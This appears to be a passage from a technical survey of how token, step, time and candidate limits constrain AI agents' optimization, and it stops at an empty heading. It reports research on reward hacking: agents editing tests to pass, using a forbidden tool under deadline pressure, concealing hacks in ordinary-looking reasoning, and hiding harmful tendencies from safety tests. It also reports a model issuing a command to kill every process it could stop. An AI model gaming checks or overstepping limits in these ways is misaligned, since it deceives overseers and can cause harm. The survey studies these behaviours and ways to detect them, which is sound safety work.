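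### Where more reasoning brings better behaviour

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, found that reasoning consistently made language models more likely to recommend honesty in moral dilemmas where being honest means losing something. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise, which the researchers varied from $1,000 to $100,000. Open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families had to recommend honesty or deception, either at once or after reasoning for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. They recommended honesty about 80% of the time when they answered at once, and more often when they reasoned first. Longer reasoning generally produced a larger increase.

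The written reasoning only partly explains the models' honesty. Yuan and colleagues gave another model the reasoning with the final decision cut off and asked it to predict the recommendation. It was right about 97% of the time when the recommendation was honest and 53% of the time, close to chance, when it was deceptive. Rewording the question, sampling a new answer or adding noise to the model's internal activity also turned deceptive answers honest much more often than it turned honest answers deceptive. The researchers suggest that honest answers occupy larger and more stable regions of a model's internal states, so almost any extended reasoning tends to move the model towards them.

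Kaplan's October 2026 study starts from a model whose training may have damaged its behaviour. He trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. He then asked each copy unrelated questions, such as whether it would take more resources or access than a task needs, and counted the share of answers that declined. Using forced early stopping, he varied the reasoning from nothing to 4,096 tokens. The figures for the two harmful versions below follow from the differences he reports:

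| Medical advice in training | No reasoning | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 84.4% | 93.9% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| 75% harmful | 63.5% | 89.2% | 93.0% | 92.3% |
| All harmful | 44.6% | 73.5% | 79.1% | 79.8% |

Every version of the model gave more aligned answers when it reasoned, and most of the improvement came from the first 256 tokens of reasoning. In most runs with a 256-token limit, the limit cut the model off before it finished reasoning.

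Kaplan treats this as a warning as well as good news. With its usual reasoning, the version trained on 75% harmful advice was indistinguishable from the version trained on correct advice, so it would pass a safety test run that way. Without reasoning, the gap in aligned answers was 30 points in his main comparison. The version trained on harmful advice gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off, so the model still had a harmful tendency that reasoning mostly kept out of its answers.

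Misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer made up less than 2% of replies, which is evidence against the idea that the model reasoned its way to a bad intention and then concealed it. Kaplan suggests instead that the harmful training examples, which contained no reasoning, may have changed mainly how the model behaves when it answers directly. Kaplan also suggests that reasoning may restore some of the effect of the model's original safety training. Part of the effect could arise because versions that all score near 100% have little room to differ, but a 30-point gap is too large for that to explain on its own.

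"Hiding" is a fair word from a tester's point of view, though the better behaviour is real for a user who always runs the model with reasoning on. After the test, someone may shorten the reasoning to save money or to comply with a cap. A cap meant to weaken a dangerous optimizer could then bring out behaviour that the safety testers never saw. Kaplan recommends testing models with reasoning both on and off, and a developer who imposes a token cap would also need to test at the cap.

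### Tasks, incentives and training

The two groups of experiments measure different things. In the train puzzles and the software tasks, a checker decides whether the model succeeded, and it has a gap that extra reasoning can help the model find and exploit. In the dilemmas and Kaplan's questions, the model recommends an action or describes what it would do. It gains nothing from a bad answer, so there is no loophole for extra reasoning to reveal.

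The honest option is also harder in some tests than in others. A model can recommend honesty by answering with one letter, however much the person in the story would lose by being honest. But it may be unable to find the rule behind a hard train puzzle, and the sales agent can't reach its quota honestly. In the last two cases, longer reasoning gives a model more time to discover that honest work will not succeed.

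Training appears to matter most. GPT-5-mini belongs to a family of models that developers trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns rewards for answers that pass an automatic check. In Helff and colleagues' tests, models without this kind of training, such as GPT-4o and Ministral, took no shortcuts. To test whether the training caused the shortcuts, the researchers trained two copies of one model that differed only in the checker. The copy trained with the label-only checker learned to take shortcuts, but the copy whose checker renamed the objects did not.

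Broader comparisons show similar results. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the later model in each pair gamed tasks between 32% and 170% more often. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on other tasks, perhaps because much of the training was on coding problems. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also found higher rates of exploitation in models whose later training was mainly reinforcement learning. Models whose later training was broader, with more weight on safety and helpfulness, almost never exploited the tasks.

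Most of these results fit the hypothesis that longer reasoning moves a model towards whatever its training rewarded in that kind of situation. On a coding task that may be passing the tests by any route, and in a conversation about honesty it may be the honest answer. The hypothesis doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 became less willing to be switched off with no score at stake, or why Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales even though a quota rewarded such sales. None of the experiments varies task, incentive and training together, so how much each contributes is uncertain.

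### Hacks that need little reasoning

Even if longer reasoning always made cheating more likely, a token cap could fail, because the cheating itself may take few tokens. Like the limit on tool calls in the running example, the cap could block the honest repair while allowing the test edit.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, used this weakness to detect hacks. They trained models on maths and coding problems with deliberate loopholes. In one version, the correct answer to a maths problem appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. The models learned to use it while still writing what looked like an ordinary solution, so counting the tokens or reading the reasoning revealed little. During training, the length of the reasoning and the KL divergence from the model before training changed in much the same way for models that hacked and models that didn't.

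Their method, called TRACE, asks how much of the reasoning the model needed. It cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces the model to answer each time and records the average proxy reward. If $r(t)$ is the reward after keeping a fraction $t$ of the reasoning, the score is the area under the curve:

$$\text{score} = \int_0^1 r(t)\,dt$$

An honest solution that earns no reward until 90% of its reasoning is in place, and full reward from then on, scores 0.1. A hack of the same length that earns full reward after 10% of its reasoning scores 0.9. Wang and colleagues flag a response when it scores higher than the average for the same model before training, because they assume the earlier model did not hack.

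In one maths experiment, TRACE came close to a perfect detection score of 1.0, while a larger model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating levelled off near 0.7. In the matching coding experiment, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1. The loopholes in these experiments were artificial, and the method depends on the hack being easier than the task. It would be less useful against an agent that spends an hour finding a subtle flaw in its tests.

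A cap on reasoning tokens also has no effect when the model writes no reasoning. In one coding experiment, the checker accepted any program that contained the word "else". A small model responded by writing no reasoning and still collected the reward. Even a cap of zero reasoning tokens would have allowed that hack.

Some hacks take more tokens to find. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on the word game Wordle, using a computer that also held a file with the solution. The researchers hid the file at six levels of difficulty, from an obvious location to an encrypted file deep in a maze of folders, and cheating fell steadily as the file became harder to reach. Two of the models cheated in every run at the easiest level and in none at the others. A tight token cap might therefore prevent hacks that take a long search to find. It offers much less protection against hacks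 that are easy to find, and it may leave a model too few tokens to do the task properly.

### Long reasoning as a sign of confusion

A high token count can also mean that the model is distracted. Gema and colleagues asked models trivial questions, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, and added irrelevant numbers. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer and kept returning to the irrelevant details. Optimization strength is supposed to measure how far a model pushes the result towards a higher score, and the extra tokens did not push it in that direction.

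Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether errors after long reasoning look like the pursuit of a wrong goal. They ran models many times on the same task and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. Incoherence here means variance divided by total error. Suppose a task has a single test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An agent that fails every time has an error of 1, all of it bias, so its incoherence is zero. An agent that passes in half its runs has an error of 0.5, with 0.25 from bias and 0.25 from variance, so its incoherence is 50%.

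On science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, models behaved less coherently when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Question difficulty could explain this, since models reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs with longer than usual reasoning were less coherent than shorter ones, although their accuracy was about the same.

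Deliberately raising the reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps because a larger budget lets a model correct its mistakes. A cap counts a thousand extra tokens the same way whether a developer allowed them or the model used them because it was struggling, even though the two had different consequences in these experiments.

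Incoherent errors can still do damage, and Hägele and colleagues compare them to industrial accidents. Their results also don't show that long reasoning is safe from reward hacking, because they believe their tasks had no meaningful gap between the score and the goal. A coding agent that passed the tests by cheating would have counted as correct. Where the training objective is badly specified, they expect consistent pursuit of the wrong objective to become the main source of error as models grow more capable.

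### Computation that a token limit leaves out

A limit on reasoning tokens restricts only text, and a model can do relevant computation that doesn't appear as text. Some experimental models reason in latent space, passing internal numerical states forward instead of writing words. Even in ordinary models, the content of the written reasoning may not account for all of its effect. Kaplan replaced his model's reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots. For the version trained on 75% harmful advice, the gap in aligned answers shrank from 23 points to 15, compared with a gap of 5 points after real reasoning of the same length. He treats the result as exploratory, but it suggests that having a reasoning phase changes a model's answers even when the phase contains only filler.

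Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained a detector on the internal activity of small models to estimate, token by token, how much a model resembled one trained to exploit its reward. They then tested models whose training data contained varying shares of reward-hacking examples. When the share was 5% or 10%, asking the model to reason first strengthened the detector's signal in Llama and Falcon models, but did so less or not at all in Qwen. Reasoning did not strengthen the signal in models with harmless training, so it appeared to amplify an existing tendency rather than create one. The signal could grow while the model's visible behaviour stayed the same.

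An agent that can't reason before each action can also get around the limit simply by taking more actions. On tasks that the smaller GPT-5.6-luna solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues found that it averaged 5.4 model calls at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning switched off. The runs without reasoning cost more than four times as much because the agent had to reread its growing history at every step.

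## Steps, actions and time

An agent with limited reasoning can compensate by acting more often, so a designer might cap its actions as well. Developers already set such limits, mostly to control costs. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), most of the open models were limited to 250 steps and $3. Claude Opus 5 was limited to 250 steps, $5 and 90 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models had only the 90-minute limit.

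### What each limit counts

| Limit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Steps or turns | Rounds of the agent loop | How much the agent does in each round |
| Tool calls | Requests to run a tool | What each call does, and the reasoning between calls |
| Wall-clock time | Elapsed time, including time spent waiting for tools | How fast the model and hardware are, and how many agents work at once |
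| Spending | Usually the price of the tokens the model reads and writes | Cheap actions with large effects, and often any money the agent itself spends |

Limits on turns and limits on tool calls can classify the same runs differently. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) compares agents that keep their full history with agents that keep a compressed one and have to look things up again. A limit of 24 turns stopped most runs of both kinds. The researchers also checked which runs stayed within a budget of twice a reference amount of tool use, though they didn't enforce it. All ten full-history runs stayed within that budget, but none did at two of the compression settings.

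When an agent has several limits, often only one of them constrains it. *CodeClash* (2025), a programming competition for language models, allows 30 turns and $1 per round. Some models often use up their turns, but almost none reach the dollar limit. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), where coding agents write programs to control robots, no attempt reaches the token limit, so the time limit is the one that constrains them. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (2026) instead counts tokens, compilations and seconds against a single limit, which requires someone to decide how many tokens should count the same as one second.

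"Spending" can also mean either the computation an agent uses or the resources its actions commit in the world. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these into an internal and an external budget. In its warehouse simulation, an agent orders stock over 24 weeks, and the external budget covers money, time and storage space. A very large order takes hardly more tokens to place than a small one, so a $3 limit on model use doesn't limit the size of the order.

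### A step has no fixed size

A single tool call may read a short file or start a program that runs for hours. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents millions of similar questions to answer within 10 hours and 5 million tokens. Asking a language model each question separately would have gone far over budget, so the agents had to build something that used less of it, such as a small program. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned that it should monitor its budget, then launched a script to label thousands of examples with one model request after another. The budget ran out soon afterwards. A step counter would have recorded the launch as a single step.

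Designers who control the whole environment can avoid this problem by counting larger actions more heavily. In *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026), a simulated world for testing scientific exploration, an agent has 200 counted actions. It can give up all its remaining ones in a single move, but each of them still counts toward the limit. A harness that passes arbitrary commands to a real computer, however, usually can't determine in advance how much a command will do.

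A time limit does count long programs. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, split the time of each step into two parts. If the model spends $g_i$ seconds generating text at step $i$ and its tool then takes $w_i$ seconds, a run of $N$ steps lasts

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (g_i + w_i).$$

Suppose a model needs 10 seconds of generation per step and has a limit of 10 minutes. It can complete 50 steps if each tool call takes 2 seconds, but only 10 if each call takes 50 seconds.

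The same time limit can favour different models depending on how quickly the environment responds. Ma and colleagues had models of several sizes play text adventure games under a time limit. When the game replied instantly, a model with 8 billion parameters beat one with 32 billion on one of the games because it could play more moves. When each reply took about 50 seconds, all the models made a similar number of moves and the largest did best on every game.

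A time limit can also restrict one model and barely affect another. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), the session limit stopped 12.6% of a 31B model's runs on one set of tasks but only 0.3% of the runs of a smaller model, E4B. The two models ran on different hardware, so model size may not be the only reason. Dependence on hardware is a weakness of time as a measure, because faster chips let a model do more within the same limit.

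### What happens when the cap rises

If steps measured optimization strength, agents allowed more steps should score higher. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, tested this with four open models small enough to run locally. The agents attempted 361 tasks on an ordinary desktop computer, using only screenshots, with a limit of 15, 50 or 100 steps. For most models, the success rate barely changed. The Qwen3 models improved somewhat between 15 and 50 steps but little after that, while the cost kept rising.

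With extra steps, the type of failure changed more than the number. In the one model whose failures Lee and Choi broke down by limit, fewer runs ended because the agent ran out of steps, but more ended with the agent wrongly treating the task as complete. Wrongly treating a task as complete is arguably worse for the user, because a run stopped by a limit is at least visibly unfinished. These were small models, and the extra steps mostly let them continue with a wrong approach.

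Other agents make better use of extra steps, up to a point. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) varied the limit from 50 to 300 steps on hard web-search questions. Higher limits let the agent solve some of the hardest questions, but most successful runs finished well before the limit and most failed runs reached it, so a high step count usually meant the agent was struggling. In *EpiBench* (2026), which tests research tasks with text and images, success rose when the limit went from 5 tool calls to 10 but barely changed between 10 and 15.

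The same step limit can constrain one agent and not another. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) asked coding agents to write checks for whether a program meets its specification. Two open-weight agents submitted anything on only 68% and 77% of tasks when limited to 30 steps, but both reached 95% when the limit was raised to 50. GPT-5.6 Sol's results didn't depend on the limit.

More time can also improve a visible score without fixing the problems the score misses. In *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), three coding agents wrote software tests that used stand-ins for parts of a program. With 60 seconds, about 10% of the Java tests and 5% of the Python tests ran successfully. With 600 seconds, more than 90% did in both languages. But gaps in the stand-ins' faithfulness persisted, so a developer who looked only at whether the tests ran would have overestimated the improvement.

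Results from a single run at each step limit need some caution. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) tested Nemotron-3-Ultra on 30 problems with limits of 25, 50 and 150 steps. The model's lowest score, 21, came from the first run at 50 steps. That run alone would have made the limit seem to matter a great deal, but two repeats at 50 steps both scored 27.

### Whether agents know and respect their budgets

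A limit would do less damage to useful work if agents could plan around it. To test whether they can, Lin and colleagues recorded runs without a budget and then replayed each one to the same model, stopping after every turn. Each time, the model had to estimate a range for the resources it still needed or declare the task impossible. For runs that ended in success, a range from $L$ to $H$ scored

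$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{H-L}{R}\right)$$

if it contained the true remaining amount $R$, and zero otherwise. If the model needed another 10,000 tokens, a guess of 8,000 to 12,000 would score 0.6. A guess of 11,000 to 12,000 would score zero, despite being narrower.

All five models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tended to underestimate what they still needed in all four environments. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Skill at a task correlated only weakly (about 0.35) with skill at estimating what it would require.

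The estimates were still useful. Stopping each run as soon as the model declared it impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Unlike a fixed cap, this kind of rule adapts to the task. But it relies on the agent's judgement, so it is better suited to saving money than to restraining an agent that is overconfident or misreports its progress.

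Agents also overrun budgets that they can check. Sonthalia and colleagues gave their agents tools that showed the remaining time and tokens, and warned them that the harness would end the run at either limit. Even so, 21 of 60 runs used up their tokens, eight of them before delivering the required file. The researchers then repeated the 21 runs without enforcing the budget. Claude Opus 5's score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But across all 60 runs, the number that fell clearly short of what the same model achieved when it answered questions one at a time only dropped from 48 to 47, so the budget was seldom the main obstacle.

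Some models rarely check the time, even when they have a deadline. Ma and colleagues gave models three quarters of their usual time for maths problems, along with a tool that showed the time elapsed. On one set of problems, GPT-5.1 used the tool 8% of the time and finished 34% of the problems before the deadline. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to manage its time better. Late answers earned no reward, and correct answers within the limit earned more as the model used more of the time allowed. The trained model met more deadlines, but a reward like this also teaches an agent to use as much of its limit as it can.

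*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether telling an agent its budget helps. A small open model repaired faulty programs under a cap on total tokens that allowed about two attempts. Some runs included a sentence stating the budget, while others included an irrelevant sentence of similar length as a placebo.

| Condition | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
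|---|---|---|
| No effective cap | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Cap, no added sentence | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Cap, irrelevant sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Cap, budget stated | 57.9% | 1,053 |

The cap itself lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points. Telling the agent its budget seemed to help compared with adding nothing to the prompt, but adding an irrelevant sentence helped at least as much. A running countdown of the budget didn't help either. Larger models might make better use of this information, and it might matter more in tasks that need more planning than these short repairs.

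If agents don't reliably keep to a budget, the harness has to enforce it. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a set of machine-learning research tasks, tells agents their time limit, audits the records afterwards and disqualifies runs that got around the limit. This protects a benchmark's results, but outside a benchmark any damage would already have happened before the audit. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a softer method for maths problems, in which an agent that reaches its cost limit gets a few more minutes to submit its best answer. This could prevent some of the empty results that Sonthalia and colleagues saw, but it makes the cap slightly looser.

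### Tight limits may favour shortcuts

In the running example, a cap of 10 tool calls blocks the 40-call honest repair but not the 2-call test edit. No other number solves this, because any cap that allows the repair also allows the edit.

A cap can favour cheating even if the agent doesn't react to it. Suppose the cap interrupts every honest repair, and an interrupted repair earns nothing. Test edits still make up only one in a thousand attempts, but the cap increases their share of the attempts that raise the score from one in 400 to all of them. This matters because many developers keep only the successful runs. Someone who reruns the agent until the score rises would typically get an honest repair within two or three tries without the cap. With it, they would need about a thousand tries on average and would always end up with a test edit. Training on the successful runs would also reinforce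 the cheating.

The agent might also take shortcuts because it detects that it has little time or few calls left, as *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* hypothesizes. For example, if too few steps remain for the required safety checks, it must either skip them or fail the task. Experiments have tested this hypothesis only indirectly.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a safe tool and a forbidden one that could both complete a task, with a clear warning about the harm the forbidden tool would cause. The agents then received increasingly urgent messages, some announcing a deadline less than an hour away and others announcing that only one tool call remained. By the highest level of pressure, models had used the forbidden tool in 46.9% of scenarios on average. Without pressure, OpenAI's o3 used it in only about 2% of scenarios. Every type of pressure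 raised the rate, including deadlines and scarce resources.

This result supports the worry about tight limits but doesn't isolate their effect. The safe tool always returned an error, so the agents had no honest way to succeed. The urgent messages also came from increasingly senior people and contained increasingly serious threats. Runs under pressure were longer, with up to 156 interactions compared with 12 at the start, which gave the agents more chances to misbehave. The shortages existed only in the messages, whereas a real cap of one remaining call would have ended the run after that call.

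To settle the question, an experiment would have to enforce several different caps on the same tasks, leave an honest way to complete them, and count the hacks. Nabi and colleagues came close to this design, but their agents could only submit a corrected program and had no tests to edit. Their results do suggest enforcing a limit without telling the agent about it. A developer loses little by this if stating the limit doesn't help the agent solve tasks and may encourage it to take shortcuts. This avoids the pressure that a stated limit puts on the agent, but the cap still rules out long honest runs.

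### Persistence and irreversible actions

Loose limits have risks too. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* also extended travel-planning tasks from the usual 10–20 steps to more than 50, with no human feedback, and found that agents kept to fewer of their constraints. *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes persistence as a precursor of reward hacking, since an agent that carries on after exhausting the legitimate options may look for a loophole.

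OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides the best practical case for time limits. It reports that an internal model built for very long tasks kept going where earlier models had given up, and that this persistence led to unwanted actions. The company therefore paused access until it had improved the model and its safeguards.

A simple calculation shows what a limit can achieve in such a case. If each step has an independent chance $h$ of doing something harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in $n$ steps is

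$$1-(1-h)^n.$$

If $h$ is one in a thousand, that chance is 1% over 10 steps and 63% over 1,000. Stopping early helps even more if the risk per step rises once honest work has stalled, as the accounts of persistence suggest.

But the chance of harm never falls below $h$ as long as the agent can act, and the formula ignores how bad the harm is. A single irreversible action can do serious harm. In one incident that OpenAI judged to be of low severity, a model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command timed out before it took effect, but a cap of one step would have allowed it.

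A cap on the external budget comes closer to limiting this kind of harm, because a large purchase uses more of the budget than a small one. But the cap works only for resources that the budget counts. An agent can delete the only copy of a company's database with one call, in a few seconds, without spending anything.

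## The number of candidates searched

An agent that takes a single step may have chosen it from many alternatives, so a cap could limit how many candidates the agent compares. This is appealing because, in the running example, comparing a dozen attempts almost always yields an honest repair, while comparing a thousand usually yields a test edit.

### What counts as a candidate

The simplest method is best-of-n. A model makes n independent attempts at a task, and the system returns the one that a selector scores highest. The selector can be a test suite or a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method as a random search for a high-scoring output. Wahi points out that best-of-n can return only what the base model already produces, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how rare the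 exploit is and how many attempts the model makes.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes best-of-n from tree search, which scores unfinished attempts, continues the promising ones and drops the rest. In tree search, a candidate is a partial solution, and the budget might count tokens, expanded branches or calls to the scorer. An agent can also submit an attempt, read the test results and try again. Each submission is a candidate, but later ones depend on earlier ones.

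The choice of unit can reverse a comparison of how much two agents searched. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup in which one model proposed several actions at each turn and a more capable model picked the one to run. With eight proposals per turn, the K2-Horizon model averaged about 34 turns per attempt, down from 70 without selection. Counting steps would give half as much activity, but the model proposed about 270 actions instead of 70, and the two models together wrote 5.6 times as many tokens. Counting complete attempts would give one in both cases.

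### From candidates to bits

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, rescale proxy scores so that the base policy's outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. An output's rescaled score is then the share of the base policy's outputs that score lower. On this scale, the best of $n$ independent draws averages

$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The best of 9 draws therefore lands on average at the edge of the top 10%, and the best of 99 at the edge of the top 1%. In general, best-of-n reaches roughly the top $1/n$ of the base policy, which is $\log_2 n$ bits on Yudkowsky's scale. A thousand candidates buy about 10 bits and a million about 20. Averaging the bits of each result, instead of converting the average rank, gives a slightly higher figure:

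$$\frac{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}}{\ln 2}.$$

This exceeds $\log_2 n$ by between 0.8 and 1.5 bits.

Each doubling of $n$ adds about one bit, so going from 10 candidates to 20 strengthens the selection about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The KL divergence from the base policy grows about as slowly. Both formulas for bits assume that no two outputs tie, but the running example has only three score levels, so an honest repair counts as 1.3 bits however many attempts it beat.

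### The running example

The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts is a test edit follows the same formula as the chance of a harmful action over $n$ steps. With a probability of 0.1% per attempt, it is

$$1-0.999^n.$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses this formula for the chance of finding a correct answer, but it applies equally to cheating. A test edit has the highest possible score, so the selector returns one whenever one appears. The results are:

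| Candidates | Fixes nothing | Honest repair | Test edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 0.2% | 98.6% | 1.2% |
| 100 | Almost never | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | Almost never | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | Almost never | Almost never | Over 99.9% |

The chance of an honest repair peaks at 12 candidates, because extra attempts mostly replace failures with repairs up to that point and repairs with test edits after it. A cap of 12 therefore allows honest work while keeping cheating rare, which no limit on tool calls could do in this example.

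Over 1,000 tasks, a developer who always compared 12 attempts would still end up with about 12 test edits, instead of one without selection. The best cap also depends on the base policy. For the earlier variant that repairs honestly in 30% of attempts and edits the tests in another 30%, best-of-12 returns a test edit 98.6% of the time.

### True quality as n grows

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under conditions that best-of-$n$ meets, average true quality has at most one turning point as the number of candidates $n$ grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the peak of the rise-and-fall pattern the hacking threshold.

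To produce the pattern deliberately, they collected 60,000 responses to one prompt from a small model. They made the proxy score equal to the true score except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. True quality rose with $n$ and then fell. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, which stood in for true quality, and flipped a quarter of the preferences in some runs to imitate disagreement between people. With 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, true quality again rose and then fell in some runs. In others, selecting by the proxy lowered true quality from the start, so it was best not to select at all.

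Two remedies weaken the selection without changing the proxy score. A developer can set $n$ where the true score peaks, which requires true scores for a sample of outputs. Or the developer can use soft best-of-n, which picks candidate $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its proxy score. At $\lambda=0$ the pick is random, and at very high $\lambda$ the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. When proxy and true scores conflicted only in the top 5% of responses, a well-chosen $\lambda$ raised average true quality by 10% over ordinary best-of-n, with the gain starting at about 50 candidates.

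The remaining remedy is to draw the number of candidates at random from a Poisson distribution. When scores are evenly spread, the result is very close to the exponential formula that Cross and colleagues use for optimizing power, so raising the average number of candidates has nearly the same effect as raising their $k$.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, keep $n$ and change the score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, where the reward model is also less trustworthy, so the selector subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward. They tested up to 512 candidates from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on questions with known answers. The table gives the peak accuracy, followed by the accuracy at 512 candidates:

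| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| Mixed hard reasoning (BBH-Hard) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

In the last row, with 512 candidates, the reward model chose a correct answer less than 2% of the time, while a selector that ignored the reward and preferred typical answers stayed above 22%. In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer to a word problem about laundry first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Without trying to deceive anyone, the language model occasionally wrote wrong answers that looked impressive, and selection picked them out.

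Bhandari and colleagues found no such decline in agents. They used another model to check 2,300 passing attempts for reward hacking, and it flagged 17. The rate was 0.9% without selection and 0.7% with it, and did not grow when the number of proposals per turn rose from four to eight. Both are small numbers of candidates, and the selector judged whether each action made genuine progress rather than maximizing a test score. In one flagged case, the selector still chose an attempt to access the benchmark's public code repository, reasoning that the code probably defined the expected answer, and then kept choosing actions that led to the reference solution.

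### The quality of the selector

The same number of candidates can be safe with one selector and harmful with another. If the harness in the running example restored the original tests before scoring, a test edit would score no better than an attempt that fixes nothing. Best-of-1,000 would then return a real repair almost every time.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose the scores of each group follow a bell curve. If correct answers score higher on average, by a margin $d$, but incorrect ones have a larger standard deviation, by a margin $s$, selection helps at first and then does harm. The turning point is at roughly this number of candidates:

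$$e^{d^2/(2s^2)}.$$

If correct answers score one point higher on average and their standard deviation is half a point smaller, the turning point is at about 7 candidates, but it rises to about 3,000 if they score two points higher. A moderate improvement in the selector can therefore justify a cap hundreds of times as high.

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often varied more, in which case searching more candidates eventually lowers accuracy. They propose a rule that adapts the cap to each problem. After at least 32 candidates, the rule fits two bell curves to the scores, treats the one with the higher average as the correct answers, and stops the search once it estimates that more candidates would lower accuracy. With a reward model that was particularly prone to hacking,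 the rule improved accuracy on the affected problems and used fewer samples. It would fail if test edits were common enough to form the higher-scoring group.

### Attempts that build on one another

The link between $n$ and bits holds only for independent attempts. Suppose a solution consists of ten choices with two options each, and only one of the 1,024 combinations works. Finding it is a ten-bit result whatever the method, but the number of candidates tried varies widely. Independent random guessing takes 1,024 attempts on average. A tree search that can judge each choice as it goes compares 20 partial solutions. An agent that learns after one attempt which choices were wrong needs at most two attempts.

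Real feedback is rarely that informative, and partial scores can be misleading. Hariri and colleagues note that once a tree search has dropped every branch that leads to a correct answer, no later computation can recover that answer. Such a search can therefore do better or worse than we would expect from its number of candidates.

*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much results depend on how a system directs its attempts. It compares two controllers that assigned work to the same kind of worker agents, under the same limit on model calls, to rebuild a program without its source code. One controller chose each action in a single call that included the full history. The other made separate calls to review progress, propose options, weigh the resources they would use, and decide which earlier results each worker should see.

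With Claude Opus 4.8 and 400 calls, the simpler controller passed 62.7% of hidden tests and the elaborate one passed 56.6%. With 1,200 calls, the elaborate controller did better, passing 67.2% against 65.3%. Its lead at 1,200 calls was larger with GPT-5.5, at 71.5% against 63.7%, but there the simpler controller stopped after using about 18% of its allowance.

Dahal and colleagues also separate finding a correct answer from choosing it:

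$$P(\text{correct submission}) = P(\text{found}) \times P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{found}).$$

A cap on candidates limits only the first factor. On one set of proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' confidence in their own answers scored 0.55 at separating right from wrong, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The elaborate controller's verdicts scored 0.88. The study didn't measure reward hacking, but an agent that is better at recognizing a high proxy score could exploit a flawed proxy with fewer attempts.

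### Search inside the reasoning

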